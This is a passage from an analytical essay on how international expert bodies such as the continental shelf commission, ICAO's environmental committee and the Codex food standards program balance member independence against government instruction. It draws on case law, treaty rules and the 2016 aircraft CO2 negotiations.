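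Nothing in her account suggests that the Egyptian government told Fathalla what to say. He may have believed it, which is what makes selection hard to police. Consensus can stop one member from imposing a view, but as this case shows, a determined member can hold out until the others soften the text. Consensus also works best as a filter on government views when few members are close to governments, or when those members disagree with each other. On the migrant workers committee of 2012, where eight of fourteen members were officials, it could as easily have filtered out the views of the two academics.

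In the blog post, Carraro writes that most of the actors involved consider the committees' expertise and independence satisfactory. People who work with the committees notice things that a list of job titles does not show, but they may also grow used to some deference and stop noticing it. Their opinions therefore cannot establish how members behave when a decision would go against their own government's interests.

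Her evidence on credibility is more direct, because credibility is a matter of perception. She found that visible differences in members' expertise and independence damage the standing of the committees as a whole, since people expect committees to be technical and apolitical. Interviewees saw academics as more objective than members with close government ties. So even an official who judges every case fairly can reduce trust in the committee. States that nominate officials bear only part of this loss, which may be why they continue to do it.

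### The Addis Ababa Guidelines

Before 2012 each committee had its own rules on independence. The Human Rights Committee's guidelines, which the UN secretariat reproduced in its 2012 note, made members "accountable only to the Committee and their own conscience". Members could stay in the room while the Committee questioned their own state, but could not ask questions or help draft the conclusions. They were also not to serve on UN political bodies concerned with human rights or advise any government on matters that might come before the Committee. The Committee against Torture was stricter in that it barred members employed by the state under review, whatever their nationality, and kept them out of its closed discussions. The rules on individual complaints of the committee on racial discrimination excluded members only for a personal interest or earlier involvement in the case, so members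 could in principle help judge a complaint against their own state.

The committees' chairs, who had asked for stronger guarantees, met in Addis Ababa in June 2012 and endorsed a common text, the Guidelines on the independence and impartiality of members of the human rights treaty bodies. The Addis Ababa Guidelines forbid members from seeking or accepting instructions from anyone, and from taking part when their committee reviews their own state. Members must also appear independent to a reasonable observer. On government jobs, the Guidelines state that a political tie to the executive branch compromises independence, and that members should avoid functions a reasonable observer would think incompatible with the role.

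The Guidelines do not stop a state from nominating an official or stop other states from electing one. The chairs could not have imposed such a ban, because the treaties set the conditions for election and only states can amend treaties. The members themselves, and then each committee, are responsible for enforcing the Guidelines, and the chairs recommended that every committee write them into its own rules. No outside body hears complaints. Under the covenant, a member loses the seat only if all the other members agree that he or she has stopped doing the work, which makes removal for partiality close to impossible. The rule protects partial members as well as honest members who have angered a government.

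Recusal also has a gap, because members can step aside when the Committee considers their home state's report but not when it writes a general comment, which applies to every state. Yet that may be when a government most wants a like-minded member on the Committee. A technical body that recommends common standards, such as the Air Navigation Commission, has this problem nearly all the time.

### The complaint that experts go too far

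Governments have also complained that independent members do as they please. The best-known dispute concerns reservations, the statements by which a state opts out of part of a treaty when it joins. In General Comment 24, of 1994, the Human Rights Committee claimed the task of deciding whether a reservation was compatible with the covenant. It added that a state whose reservation failed this test would normally stay bound by the treaty, including the part it had tried to opt out of. The United States and the United Kingdom objected in writing the next year. The United States argued that the drafters could have given the Committee power to issue binding interpretations but had chosen not to.

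The legal point also reflects a democratic concern. The states had agreed to a text, and eighteen committee members whom no voter had chosen were now telling them that it meant something they had not accepted. If members answer only to their committee and their conscience, a government that thinks they are wrong has nobody to appeal to.

Defenders of the committees reply that a general comment binds no one, so there is little to appeal against. A government can publish its disagreement and continue as before. It can also nominate someone else, and the states together can replace half the Committee every two years. In Alter's terms, the members are trustees for the people the covenant protects. Making them more accountable to governments would defeat the purpose, because the members review those governments.

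The reply is right about the law, but it understates the Human Rights Committee's influence. In the 2010 Diallo case, the International Court of Justice held that it did not have to follow the Committee's interpretation of the covenant but should give it great weight. An interpretation that no state voted for can therefore help decide a later binding judgment. But a complaint about the Committee does not automatically apply to a technical body like the one under the Stockholm Convention, because the Committee's general comments, unlike that body's recommendations, do not need a deciding body's approval.

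## Pay, employers and conflicts of interest after appointment

Election to a technical body for a few years does not end a member's ties to the nominating state. Treaties differ widely in how far they deal with those ties.

A geologist who works for her country's geological survey may win an unpaid seat on a treaty body. The survey still pays her salary, and her director decides whether she gets leave for the next session. A ministry has to approve her ticket, so it can reduce her influence by keeping her at home. If her work involves classified data, her country's secrecy law may make it a crime to tell the other members what she knows, even when she can see that her government's figures are wrong. She also needs the government's nomination for a second term. A government willing to go further can use the police, the passport office and the courts against her.

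### The commission that reviews seabed claims

Members of the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf judge technical data on which very large national claims depend. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state controls the resources of the seabed out to 200 nautical miles from the baselines along its coast. If the submerged edge of the continent runs further out, the state can claim more, but it must first submit its evidence to the commission. Cavnar (2009), in *Accountability and the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf*, reports that the commission fully approved submissions from Australia and New Zealand in 2008. Australia gained another 2.5 million square kilometers of seabed, and New Zealand gained another 1.7 million, more than six times its land area.

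A state's limit depends largely on where the specialists place the foot of the continental slope, which the convention defines as the point where the gradient changes most at the slope's base. The state may draw its limit up to 60 nautical miles beyond the foot, or as far as the sediment's thickness is at least 1% of the distance back to the foot, so a point 100 nautical miles out needs sediment one nautical mile thick. The limit must stay within at least one of two outer lines, one 350 nautical miles from the baselines and the other 100 nautical miles beyond the line where the water is 2,500 meters deep. States can switch between the methods from point to point to get the most territory. A seabed may have several bends that could be taken for the foot of the slope, and a specialist who picks one ten miles further out moves the 60-mile line out by about ten miles.

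No other body votes on the commission's recommendations. Limits that a state sets on the basis of them are final and binding, and a state that disagrees with the recommendations it receives has to make a revised or new submission. At ICAO, governments that dislike the experts' work can change it in the Council or file a difference. Governments other than the submitting state's can do neither here, so they have more reason to care about the experts themselves.

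States care about the outcome of their submissions to the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf. Russia made the first submission in 2001, and the following year the commission rejected large parts of it, including the Arctic limits. Russia has since made a revised submission on the Gakkel Ridge in the Arctic Ocean. According to the United Nations' *Commission on Limits of Continental Shelf Concludes Sixty-Sixth Session*, Russia's minister for natural resources led its delegation in early 2026, and Palau sent its foreign minister.

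### Who the members are

The United Nations' *Annex II. Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf* requires the commission's 21 members to be experts in geology, geophysics or hydrography (the surveying and mapping of waters and the sea floor) and to serve in their personal capacities. The states parties to the convention elect them from among their own nationals. A candidate needs two-thirds of the votes, and each region must have at least three members. Members serve five-year terms and can stand for re-election. States filled only 20 of the seats in June 2022, according to the United Nations' *Members of the Commission*.

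A subcommission of seven members normally examines each submission and drafts recommendations. The full commission can then approve them by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 21 members vote, approval requires 14 votes, so eight members can block it.

The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf's *Rules of Procedure* (2008) forbade members to seek or receive instructions from any government and required them to declare solemnly that they would act impartially. The United Nations' *Selected documents of the Commission* lists a 2024 revision, which was meant to bring the rules into line with the commission's practice. The commission's internal code of conduct, discussed below, repeats the ban on instructions. It also forbids members, even after they leave, to give any government unpublished information they learned through their position.

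### Fifteen weeks a year at the home state's expense

The rules on money are much weaker. Annex II requires the state that nominated a member to pay that member's expenses on commission duty, but it provides no salary. Most members therefore presumably depend on an employer at home, which for a geologist or hydrographer is often a state survey, a navy or a public university.

Members are away for long periods. The United Nations' *Commission on Limits of Continental Shelf Concludes Its Sixty-First Session* gives the plan for 2025 as three sessions totalling fifteen weeks. The full commission would meet for four of those weeks, and the rest were for technical work in subcommissions. Ten subcommissions were due to meet in February and March 2026, according to the United Nations' *Commission on Limits of Continental Shelf to Hold Sixty-Sixth Session at Headquarters*. Each has seven members,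 which makes seventy places, so the average member has to fill more than three. When a government refuses to pay for a member's trip, several submissions may lose a reviewer.

In 2006 the commission's chair spoke to the states parties about members' participation and warned that the commission might be unable to work efficiently and on time under the existing arrangements. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, the commission had proposed that members receive pay and expenses while they considered submissions. Twenty years later, the nominating state still bears the cost under Annex II.

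The UN General Assembly partly addressed this problem in 2000 by creating a voluntary trust fund that helps members from developing countries attend. The International Seabed Authority (2026) reports that a similar fund for its own expert commission supported every member who had asked for help to attend the July meetings. Such funds weaken the home ministry's control over travel, but they depend on donations. The regular UN budget is not entirely safe either, and at the session in early 2026 a UN official briefed the shelf commission on the effects of the UN's cash shortage.

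### Advising a state and then voting on its claim

The commission's second task is to give a coastal state scientific and technical advice, on request, while the state prepares its data. The state pays the expenses of this advice. When it makes its submission, it must name the commission members who advised it.

Members who have helped a state prepare its submission may not sit on the subcommission that examines it, and neither may the state's own nationals. But Annex II gives both groups the right to take part as members when the submission reaches the full commission, and it does not take away their vote. A member can therefore help a government prepare its submission, at that government's expense, and later vote on whether to accept it. The 2008 rules also allowed a subcommission to invite excluded members to discuss specific issues, without a vote.

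Aldino Campos, who chaired the commission in 2026, is from Portugal, whose submission a subcommission was examining that year. The rule kept him off the subcommission but let him take part in the plenary debate. He did nothing wrong, and every member whose country makes a claim will be in the same position. The Addis Ababa Guidelines for the UN treaty committees are stricter and exclude members entirely from the review of their own state.

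One reason for the more permissive rule is that few people understand the formula well, and a small country may have none of them. Another is that the seven members of the subcommission do most of the technical work, so a conflicted member in the plenary has one vote among 21 on a text that others have drafted. But a member who helped prepare the data can also act as an advocate in the closed meeting and answer every doubt about them, while a neighboring state that thinks the data are wrong has nobody there to speak for it unless one of its nationals is on the commission.

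Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what kind of body the commission is. *The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf* (2014) discusses whether it is an administrative, scientific or judicial institution. Scientific advisers often help the people whose work they later assess, but a judge who had helped to prepare one side's case could not hear it. The commission's role is formally advisory, but its approval allows a state to fix a final boundary against the rest of the world, so the judicial standard seems closer to the right one.

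The 2008 rules were looser about other conflicts. The commission had to identify members who might appear to have one, such as nationals of a state with an unresolved border with the claimant, and consider this when choosing the seven, but it did not have to exclude them. The Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf's *Internal code of conduct for members of the Commission* (2005) forbids members to use their office for private gain, but it does not require them to declare their finances or employers and sets no penalty.

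### What critics have complained about

Cavnar mainly criticizes the commission for not being accountable enough to the states that created it. It reviews claims in closed meetings, and when she wrote, only its members and the submitting state could see the full submissions and recommendations. She had advised Palau's mission to the UN and worked on Palau's submission, so she knew the procedure from a small claimant's side. Her proposals include changing the commission's composition and financing, giving other states wider access, and requiring the commission to give reasons.

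Full openness would also let a ministry check how its employee argued. Publishing the reasons but not the individual positions would largely prevent that. The commission has moved partly in this direction and now publishes summaries of its recommendations, and the UN publishes the executive summary of every submission.

Another complaint is that some claims never reach the experts. Under an annex to the commission's rules, a state involved in a land or maritime dispute with the claimant can stop the commission from considering the submission by withholding its consent. Bjørn Kunoy, a law professor, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Veto under Annex I of the CLCS Rules of Procedure* (2025) that states also use this veto where the only dispute is over the boundary between their continental shelves. In his view, neither the annex nor the convention allows that, though he admits that a chamber of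 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea seems to have read the rule more broadly. While the practice lasts, a neighboring state can block a claim by sending a letter of objection, without having to influence any of the experts.

In Global Times' *Experts at Xiamen forum warn excessive securitization and politicization* (2026), the Chinese scholar Wu Shicun complains that certain countries are urging the commission to review disputed submissions more readily. He is hardly a neutral source, since he works at a national research institute, Global Times is a state newspaper, and China has disputed claims of its own in the South China Sea. The pressure he describes is also an argument about the commission's rules, which states can legitimately debate.

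Accusations against the members are harder to prove. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. is not losing out by not having a seat on CLCS*, an American page opposed to the convention, suggests that Russia might use pressure or bribes to win a simple majority of the commission for its Arctic claim. This is speculation, and approval actually requires a two-thirds majority. The commission also refused much of Russia's first claim, which is mild evidence against the suggestion. But because the commission meets in private, there would be little evidence if a member treated a claim leniently because his own country had one pending. The absence of a proven case is therefore only weak evidence that members are impartial.

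### The narcotics board's promise of pay

The International Narcotics Control Board has stronger rules on outside jobs and pay. It monitors how states apply the UN drug treaties and examines their yearly estimates of the narcotic drugs they need for medicine and science. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, as amended in 1972, the UN Economic and Social Council elects the Board's thirteen members for renewable five-year terms. Ten are government nominees. The other three come from a list of at least five people nominated by the World Health Organization, so a specialist can join the Board without their home government's support.

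Article 9 of the drug convention requires Board members to command general confidence by their competence, impartiality and disinterestedness. The Council must also arrange for the Board's "full technical independence". During their term, members may not hold any position or engage in any activity that could impair their impartiality, but the convention does not list the forbidden posts. An official who runs a national drug-licensing office would presumably have to give up that job, while a professor of pharmacology at a state university probably would not, although the same government pays them both. The law of the sea convention has no similar rule on outside jobs for the shelf commission.

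The Council can dismiss a member who no longer meets these conditions only if at least nine of the thirteen members recommend it, so a home government cannot recall its nominee on its own. It might still force the nominee out by preventing them from traveling, because the convention treats a member who misses three consecutive sessions as having resigned.

Article 10 entitles Board members to "adequate remuneration", set by the General Assembly. A 2002 resolution set it at one US dollar a year, and the Assembly does not appear to have raised it since. The same resolution cut the honorarium for members of the Human Rights Committee, whose covenant also provides for payment, to one dollar. The UN covers Board members' travel and daily expenses, whereas members of the shelf commission have to get theirs from their governments.

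Members of the Board therefore need another income, and Article 9 limits its sources. That favors retired people and those with generous employers. A treaty's promise of pay also guarantees little when the states collectively set the amount. The Assembly's decision probably had more to do with saving money than with control, and it did not single out any member for a particular judgment, but it affects members' dependence in much the same way as a decision meant to control them.

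### Dumitru Mazilu and the refused travel permit

A government can put the harshest pressure on experts who are its own citizens and on its own territory. Their main legal protection is section 22 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which covers "experts on missions", people who perform tasks for the UN without being on its staff. The section protects them from arrest and from seizure of their baggage, makes their papers inviolable, and bars legal proceedings over what they say, write or do in the course of the mission. The International Court of Justice has twice considered whether this protection applies against an expert's home state.

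Romania nominated Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian national, to a UN human rights sub-commission of independent experts, and he won a seat in 1984. The next year the sub-commission asked him for a report on human rights and young people. He did not appear at its 1987 session. Romania's mission in Geneva said he had had a heart attack, but Mazilu wrote in letters that the authorities had made him retire from his government posts and refused him permission to travel, and that he had come under pressure to give up the report. When the UN tried to reach him, Romania objected that an investigation in Bucharest would be interference in its internal affairs.

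The Economic and Social Council asked the Court whether section 22 applied to Mazilu. Romania argued that an expert could claim these immunities only in a country to which the UN had sent him and on the way there, not in the country where he lived. The Court unanimously rejected this argument in its advisory opinion of 15 December 1989. It held that the section protects anyone to whom the UN has entrusted a mission, whether or not the person travels, and that experts can rely on it against their own state unless that state has made a valid reservation. Mazilu's term on the sub-commission had expired in 1987, but he was still protected because he had yet to write the report. The Council had not asked whether Romania had violated his immunity, and the Court did not rule on that question.

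The Court's opinion did little for Mazilu himself. He had already sent out his text through various channels, and the UN had circulated it some months earlier. The revolution that brought down the Romanian government a week after the opinion did more to free him.

### Param Cumaraswamy and the defamation suits

Malaysia acted much more mildly ten years later. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, became the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers in 1994. In 1995 a magazine quoted him in an article about Malaysian courts, and several companies and individuals sued him for defamation. Four suits together claimed 280 million ringgit, about 112 million US dollars at the time.

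The government did not bring any of these suits, but it did not help Cumaraswamy either. The UN Secretary-General found that Cumaraswamy had spoken in the course of his mission and was therefore immune, and he asked Malaysia to tell its courts. The foreign minister filed a certificate that left the question of immunity to the judges and did not mention the Secretary-General's finding. The courts allowed the first case to proceed and ordered Cumaraswamy to pay costs.

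On 29 April 1999 the Court held, by fourteen votes to one, that Cumaraswamy was immune for what he had said in the interview. It also held that Malaysia should have told its courts of the Secretary-General's finding, which creates a presumption that national courts may set aside only for the most compelling reasons. The Malaysian courts, it found, should have decided on immunity at the outset. The judges agreed unanimously that Cumaraswamy must not bear the costs.

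One can sympathize with the plaintiffs, who could not defend their reputations in their own courts because the UN Secretary-General had decided that the expert spoke as part of a UN mission. The Court treated immunity from suit and compensation as separate questions. People harmed by a UN expert can bring a claim against the UN outside the national courts, and the Secretary-General can waive the immunity. This protects the expert well, but claimants may doubt that the UN will judge itself strictly.

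The opinion was binding on Malaysia because the 1946 convention makes the Court's opinion decisive in a dispute between a state and the UN, but compliance was slow. A Malaysian judge accepted the immunity and dismissed one of the suits in July 2000, more than a year after the opinion and over three years after the litigation began. An expert who has watched a colleague go through this may well speak more carefully about their own country, even with immunity.

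The protection extends beyond human rights experts. In 1998 the UN's Legal Counsel advised that members of the shelf commission also count as experts on mission. A state that is party to the 1946 convention would therefore break it by arresting a member over a subcommission's findings, but it could probably reassign him to a minor provincial office without breaking any rule.

### What each safeguard prevents

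The table sets the main safeguards against the channels of pressure described at the start: selection, livelihood, direct instruction, reappointment and override.

| Safeguard | Pressure it removes or weakens | Pressure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and travel from a common fund | Livelihood: the nominating state's control of salary and attendance | The next job; states' joint control of the budget |
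| One non-renewable term | Reappointment | The next job; a stronger incentive to select a loyal nominee |
| Disclosure of interests | None directly, but others can see a conflict and act on it | Any influence that does not appear on the form |
| Recusal | The member's own part in a home-state case | General rules that affect every state; favors between colleagues |
| Immunity | Arrest and lawsuits over the member's work | Promotion, dismissal and renomination |

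None of these safeguards affects an override. Only a change in who may nominate members, such as the World Health Organization's list of candidates for the narcotics board, has much effect on selection.

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt, but the weakest on its own. A form that records a member's job at a ministry is of little use if nobody has the power to exclude the member. The shelf commission has some disclosure and some exclusion, since a submission must name the members who advised on it, and those members cannot sit on the subcommission that examines it. Recusal suits that commission better than it suits bodies that set common standards, because the commission considers one state's claim at a time.

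A single long term removes the hope of renomination, which recusal and immunity do not address. The European Court of Human Rights adopted this model in 2010, when its judges began serving non-renewable nine-year terms. The drawback is that experienced members have to leave. Their loss would be considerable on the shelf commission, where one submission can take years and the formula is hard to learn.

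Common pay would cost roughly 1.2 million dollars a year, assuming a rate of 200,000 dollars for a full year's work. Twenty-one members working fifteen weeks each put in 315 weeks a year, or about six full-time jobs. The sum may be less than governments suppose, and it is small beside the value of the seabed at stake. But it would pay members only while they were in New York. They would still work for someone else during the other 37 weeks, and for many that would be the state. Employing them all year would cost about 4.2 million dollars at the same rate. This would end most of their dependence on other employers during the term, but it would take working scientists away from their science.

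## How instructed delegations work and what speaks for them

Most safeguards for independent experts are meant to loosen a member's ties to a government. A state that sends an instructed delegate relies on those ties and needs a domestic procedure for deciding what the delegate should say. The United States publishes much of its procedure for ICAO and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards.

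### How the United States prepares for a food standards meeting

Codex is a joint program of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and World Health Organization. Its committees draft standards on subjects such as food additives, and the member states adopt them in the full Commission. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service set out the US delegate's duties in *International Standard-Setting Activities, Codex Alimentarius Commission* (1998), a draft policy published for comment. The delegate to each committee must be a full-time federal employee. For every agenda item, the delegate finds out the government's current position and drafts a response, which should rest on sound science and take US law and policy into account.

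Industry and members of the public can comment on draft positions before the delegate leaves. The US Department of Agriculture's *Codex Federal Register Notices and Public Meetings* announced a meeting on the draft positions for the food additives committee on 3 March 2026, almost six weeks before the session opened in Chongqing. The meeting for the committee on veterinary drug residues came only 18 days before its session. Delegates must consider the comments but need not accept them.

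U.S. agencies that disagree about a Codex position take it to a technical committee, which meets quarterly and includes officials from the food, environment, trade and foreign affairs departments. That committee can refer disputes to a policy committee of senior officials. USDA's *U.S. Codex Steering Committees* (2024) describes both as working by consensus. An agency that objects can therefore presumably hold up a position until the others meet its concerns. The agreed position is a settlement between agencies, and a delegate who changed it alone at a meeting would reopen their disagreements.

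Delegates also need a fallback, the least favorable terms they may accept. The published rules do not mention fallbacks, and if a government announced its own, other governments would soon treat it as the starting point for negotiations.

The delegation may have up to 25 members, including people from companies, universities and consumer groups who pay their own way. These members may explain a technical point with the delegate's permission, but they may not negotiate. If a proposed standard conflicts with US law or policy but still seems worth considering, the delegate may refer it to the agency that would have to accept or reject it. Afterwards the government publishes a report. USDA's *CAC46 Delegate Report*, on the 46th session of the full Commission, includes the question "Have the United States' Objectives Been Met?" under the agenda item and answers yes or no. It would not make sense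 to judge an independent expert by whether a government's objectives were met.

### Experts who lead delegations

The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), has a similar procedure for its employees on ICAO's expert panels. Under its order, the US member must "lead the U.S. delegation and serve as an expert on the panel". Before a meeting, the member lists US goals, holds preparatory meetings (with industry where appropriate) and works on issues with other states. Papers that set out a US position must go through the Interagency Group on International Aviation, where the departments of State, Defense and Commerce, among others, can comment on them. The member then resolves their comments. If an issue at the meeting needs the leadership's attention, the member can brief senior US officials in Montréal before the meeting ends.

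These steps leave room for expertise, since the member drafts the position and usually knows the subject better than the people who clear it. But once they have cleared it, that country's panel member is, under the order, in much the same situation as a Codex delegate.

The two roles also overlap on the Air Navigation Commission. The FAA's *ICAO and International Training* calls the US commissioner an "independent technical advisor" and, in the same paragraph, lists the commissioner as an alternate US representative on the Council. The same person may therefore help write a recommendation as an individual and then speak for the government when the Council considers it.

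Members of the ICAO Council itself do not claim to be independent. The US representative is an ambassador whom the President appoints. Governments can replace their representatives when they like, though some stay for a long time. ICAO's list for the 2022–2025 Council shows that Mexico's representative had held the post since May 2007. Long-serving delegates gain experience that many independent experts lack because their terms are short. However, a permanent body of delegates also has drawbacks. The UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2019) found the division of work between the Council and ICAO's secretariat unclear, and suggested that clarifying it would stop the Council from spending effort on matters better left to the secretariat.

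### Who sits on ICAO's environmental committee

The Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection recommends limits on aircraft noise and emissions to the ICAO Council, which created it in 1983. In September 2025 the committee had 34 members and 20 observers, according to ICAO, and the observers included the associations of airlines and aircraft manufacturers.

ICAO lists the committee on its website under "Council-appointed expert bodies", beside the Air Navigation Commission. But it lists the committee's members as states, and doesn't name individuals or say in what capacity they serve. When the committee agreed on the first carbon dioxide standard for aircraft in February 2016, ICAO (2016) announced that 170 international experts had recommended it unanimously. A Reuters report carried by Airwise, *ICAO Agrees Aircraft CO2 Emissions Standards* (2016), described some or all of them as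 negotiators from 22 countries.

Reuters' description fits the events better, because the participants arrived with national positions and limits on what they would accept. ICAO nevertheless considered the meeting technical and not political, and for that reason refused credentials to members of the European Parliament who had asked to attend.

### How the carbon dioxide limit was settled

The committee had ten options for the strictness of the standard, with ten the strictest. All ten relied on technology already flying in 2016. New aircraft types and existing types still in production had separate limits. The main dispute concerned aircraft over 60 tonnes, nearly all of which Boeing and Airbus make. Transport & Environment's *ICAO decides CO2 standard* gives the opening positions, which became public because someone mistakenly posted a confidential briefing on the European Parliament's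 website. The group campaigns for cleaner transport and belonged to the coalition that asked for level ten, but Reuters reported similar figures from documents it had seen. The group's later article, *A flying fairy tale*, gives the agreed levels.

| Large aircraft | New types | Types in production |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 9 | 8–9 |
| European Union | 7 or above | 6 or above |
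| Manufacturers' association | 6 | 2 |
| Agreed in February 2016 | 8.5 | 7 |

The airlines' association, IATA, opposed the standard altogether.

The negotiators' fallback positions leaked as well. According to Airwise's *ICAO Seeks Agreement On Aircraft Emission Rules* (2016), European representatives said they would not go above level 6 for large aircraft in production, while the United States and Canada would not go below 7 and at one stage did not rule out breaking off the talks. One side therefore had to change its position, or the parties had to find something else to trade.

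The delegations compromised on the date. The agreement set level 7 for aircraft in production from 2023 but let manufacturers keep building aircraft that failed it until 2028. Transport & Environment estimates that the delay reduced carbon dioxide savings up to 2040 by 200 to 300 million tonnes. By its figures, the US proposal would have achieved 85% of the savings possible under the strictest option and the European minimum 45%, but the final deal achieves less than 30%. If those figures are right, the compromise saved less than either side's opening proposal would have. A committee looking only at the level would have missed this, because level 7 looks like a fair compromise between 6 and 8.5.

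It is still unclear who wanted the delay. The Airbus A380 could reach only about level 6, and Bill Hemmings of Transport & Environment told Agence Europe (*Aviation edges towards agreement on limiting CO2 emissions*) that the date gave manufacturers time to recover their investment in aircraft such as the A380. In an article, his organization instead suspects the United States, because Boeing had large orders for freighter and military tanker versions of the 767, which met only a low level. It admits that this is speculation because the talks were held behind closed doors. Both explanations involve a government protecting a particular aircraft, and neither has much to do with technical feasibility.

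Other observers judged the result less harshly. In *UN agency’s new efficiency standard takes first step on aircraft carbon emissions*, the Environmental Defense Fund said the limit for new aircraft types appeared ambitious, but it was less impressed by the limit for aircraft already in production. Physics Today's *UN panel releases draft of rule limiting aircraft emissions* (2016) gave a modest estimate of a possible 4% cut in the fuel that new aircraft use at cruising speed.

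ICAO had also consulted independent specialists earlier. They found in 2010 that regulatory pressure could cut the fuel burn of new aircraft by roughly 1.5% to 1.7% a year, according to a critical paper submitted to ICAO's 2016 Assembly. The committee recommended a fixed limit that stays constant until somebody revises it. This does not prove that the delegates ignored the evidence, because the specialists were estimating what engineers could achieve, while the committee had to decide what to require. But a fixed limit loses its effect as ordinary commercial improvement catches up with it, and the committee had reason to expect that from the specialists' figures.

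### The case for instructed delegates

Delegates answer to elected governments. A strict aircraft standard can end a production line and the jobs on it, and voters can punish a government that agrees to one, but they can't punish an independent expert. Defenders of the American Codex procedure also say it shows that instructions need not be secret. Karen Stuck, in a presentation on how the US Codex office works, argued that having "no secrets" fosters trust in the government. Consumers Union (1998), a consumer group, strongly supported the draft rules for delegates, partly because they included an instruction to consult public interest groups.

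The aircraft standard gives this claim some support. Although the United States has a large aircraft manufacturer, it asked for much stricter limits than the manufacturers wanted, in line with the climate policy of the administration at the time. A panel of aircraft engineers acting without instructions might well have asked for weaker limits.

But the European side of the same negotiation shows how the chain of accountability can fail. Emails that Transport & Environment later obtained show that Airbus edited the European position paper. According to *We can live with this*, Airbus received the proposed levels and dates on 4 December 2015 and replied with the words of that title three minutes later. Transport & Environment's *Airbus' hold on EU aviation policy exposed* adds that the European Commission had checked changes with Germany and Spain, which have stakes in the company, and that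 Airbus asked for confirmation that the EU would respect its "red lines". Governments are entitled to consult the companies they regulate, and the American procedures provide for it. But the public was not supposed to see the European position, so Europeans could hardly hold anyone to account for it. They learned of it by accident, and the emails came out only after an 18-month appeal, which Airbus and ICAO had opposed.

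Even under a well-run procedure, a delegate answers only to one country, but emissions harm people everywhere. Many governments that send delegates to treaty bodies were also never freely elected.

**Delegates can bring confidential national data.** Secrecy laws can prevent an independent expert from sharing such data, but a delegate can ask the government for permission, and the agencies that approve the delegate's position can supply the figures. This is an advantage where governments hold the best data. But a government can choose to release only the data that helps its case, and other delegations cannot easily tell. At the environmental committee, the sensitive data belonged largely to manufacturers and airlines rather than to governments, and their associations have their own observer seats. Transport & Environment argued that the committee could protect such data without keeping every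 discussion secret.

**Instructed delegates know what their state will carry out.** Many US Codex delegates are serving regulators. USDA's *U.S. Codex Program Officials* lists people from the Food and Drug Administration and the Food Safety and Inspection Service, whose agencies would apply the standard at home. They can warn a committee early that a test is too expensive or a limit has no basis in national law. An independent panel can get some of this information from written comments, but it can't ask follow-up questions that way.

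Delegates also have a reason to exaggerate. The Europeans said they would not go above level 6 and accepted level 7 within days. They may have kept to their position in substance, since the later cut-off made level 7 much easier to accept. Either way, the other negotiators would have been wrong to treat the original statement as evidence of what Europe could do. When a delegate says something is impossible, the listener has to work out whether it is a technical judgment or a bargaining position, and the delegate may have been told not to say which.

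The best argument for instructed delegations may be that they can commit the state. Governments are likely to adopt a number they have bargained over, but an expert panel can produce an excellent number that no government accepts. After the 2016 agreement, Rutherford of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, expected the recommendation to be "pretty much final", according to 50SKYSHADES's *Airline industry set to show it is serious about CO2*. The difficult part was over before the Council voted. Delegates can also line up allies. In a letter published by NASDA, the association of US state agriculture departments, farm groups thank officials for uniting the American side behind "a single strategy" at a Codex meeting in Rome and building a coalition around it.

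The commitment is limited because individual nations would still have to decide how to enforce the standard, as Boeing's Felgar pointed out in the same article. A delegate also speaks only for the current government, and this weakness underlies Majone's case for independent bodies. Instructed delegates are good at getting a rule adopted, but they give other states little assurance that the next revision will follow the evidence.

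### Surveys of officials on European Union committees

A title such as "expert" or "representative" may change little if the person holding it works for a government. The European Union offers a way to check, because similar national officials sit on committees with different formal roles. In Commission expert committees, they advise the European Commission while it prepares proposals. In Council working groups, they negotiate on behalf of their governments. In comitology committees, they represent member states and vote on the detailed measures by which the Commission carries out EU law.

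Egeberg, Schaefer and Trondal (2003), in *The many faces of EU committee governance*, surveyed 218 national officials from 14 member states who had attended EU committee meetings. In all three kinds of committee, the officials reported that expertise counted for more than a country's size. They most often expressed loyalty to national institutions, but a considerable proportion also felt that they belonged to the committee. Behavior differed significantly between committees. It was strongly intergovernmental in the Council and comitology groups and more mixed in the Commission's committees.

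The comitology result is the most useful one for judging how much the formal role affects officials' behavior. The Commission chairs both the comitology committees and its own expert committees, and national civil servants attend both. If the chair or the officials' profession determined their behavior, they should behave similarly in both. Instead, their behavior in comitology resembled that in the Council, where officials also represent their states, which suggests that the formal role has an effect of its own.

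The evidence has limits. Nobody assigned officials to committees at random, and ministries may send different people to a vote than to an early discussion. Expert committees also meet when less is at stake, which makes it easier for their members to be open-minded. The survey recorded what officials said about themselves and their meetings, and those accounts may be more flattering than their voting records.

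Trondal and Veggeland (2003), who studied national civil servants on the Commission's expert committees, treat the tension between political loyalty and professional autonomy as a classic problem of public administration that already exists in civil servants' work at home. A good civil servant gives frank technical advice and also carries out the minister's decision. The same person can probably do either on an international committee, depending on what the committee and the ministry ask for.

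This would explain why the word "expert" meant so little at ICAO's environmental committee. Its participants were called experts, but they bargained over positions their governments had fixed before the meeting. Officials on the Commission's expert committees also kept their national loyalties, but they were giving advice and did not have to cast their country's vote. A treaty that wants government specialists to act as experts would have to stop ministries from approving the specialists' positions in advance, which is much harder to enforce than a change of title.

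## Cases in which experts and delegates ruled on the same question

The surveys of EU officials recorded what officials said about their own behavior. A firmer comparison is possible where experts and delegates both answered the same technical question on record. There are such cases in food safety, drug control, protection of the ozone layer and trade in dangerous chemicals.

### Ractopamine

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle put on more muscle and less fat. The United States permits it, while the European Union bans such growth promoters and refuses meat from animals given them. Codex had to decide how much of the drug could remain in meat. Its residue limits have legal consequences because World Trade Organization agreements presume that a national food rule is lawful if it follows a Codex standard.

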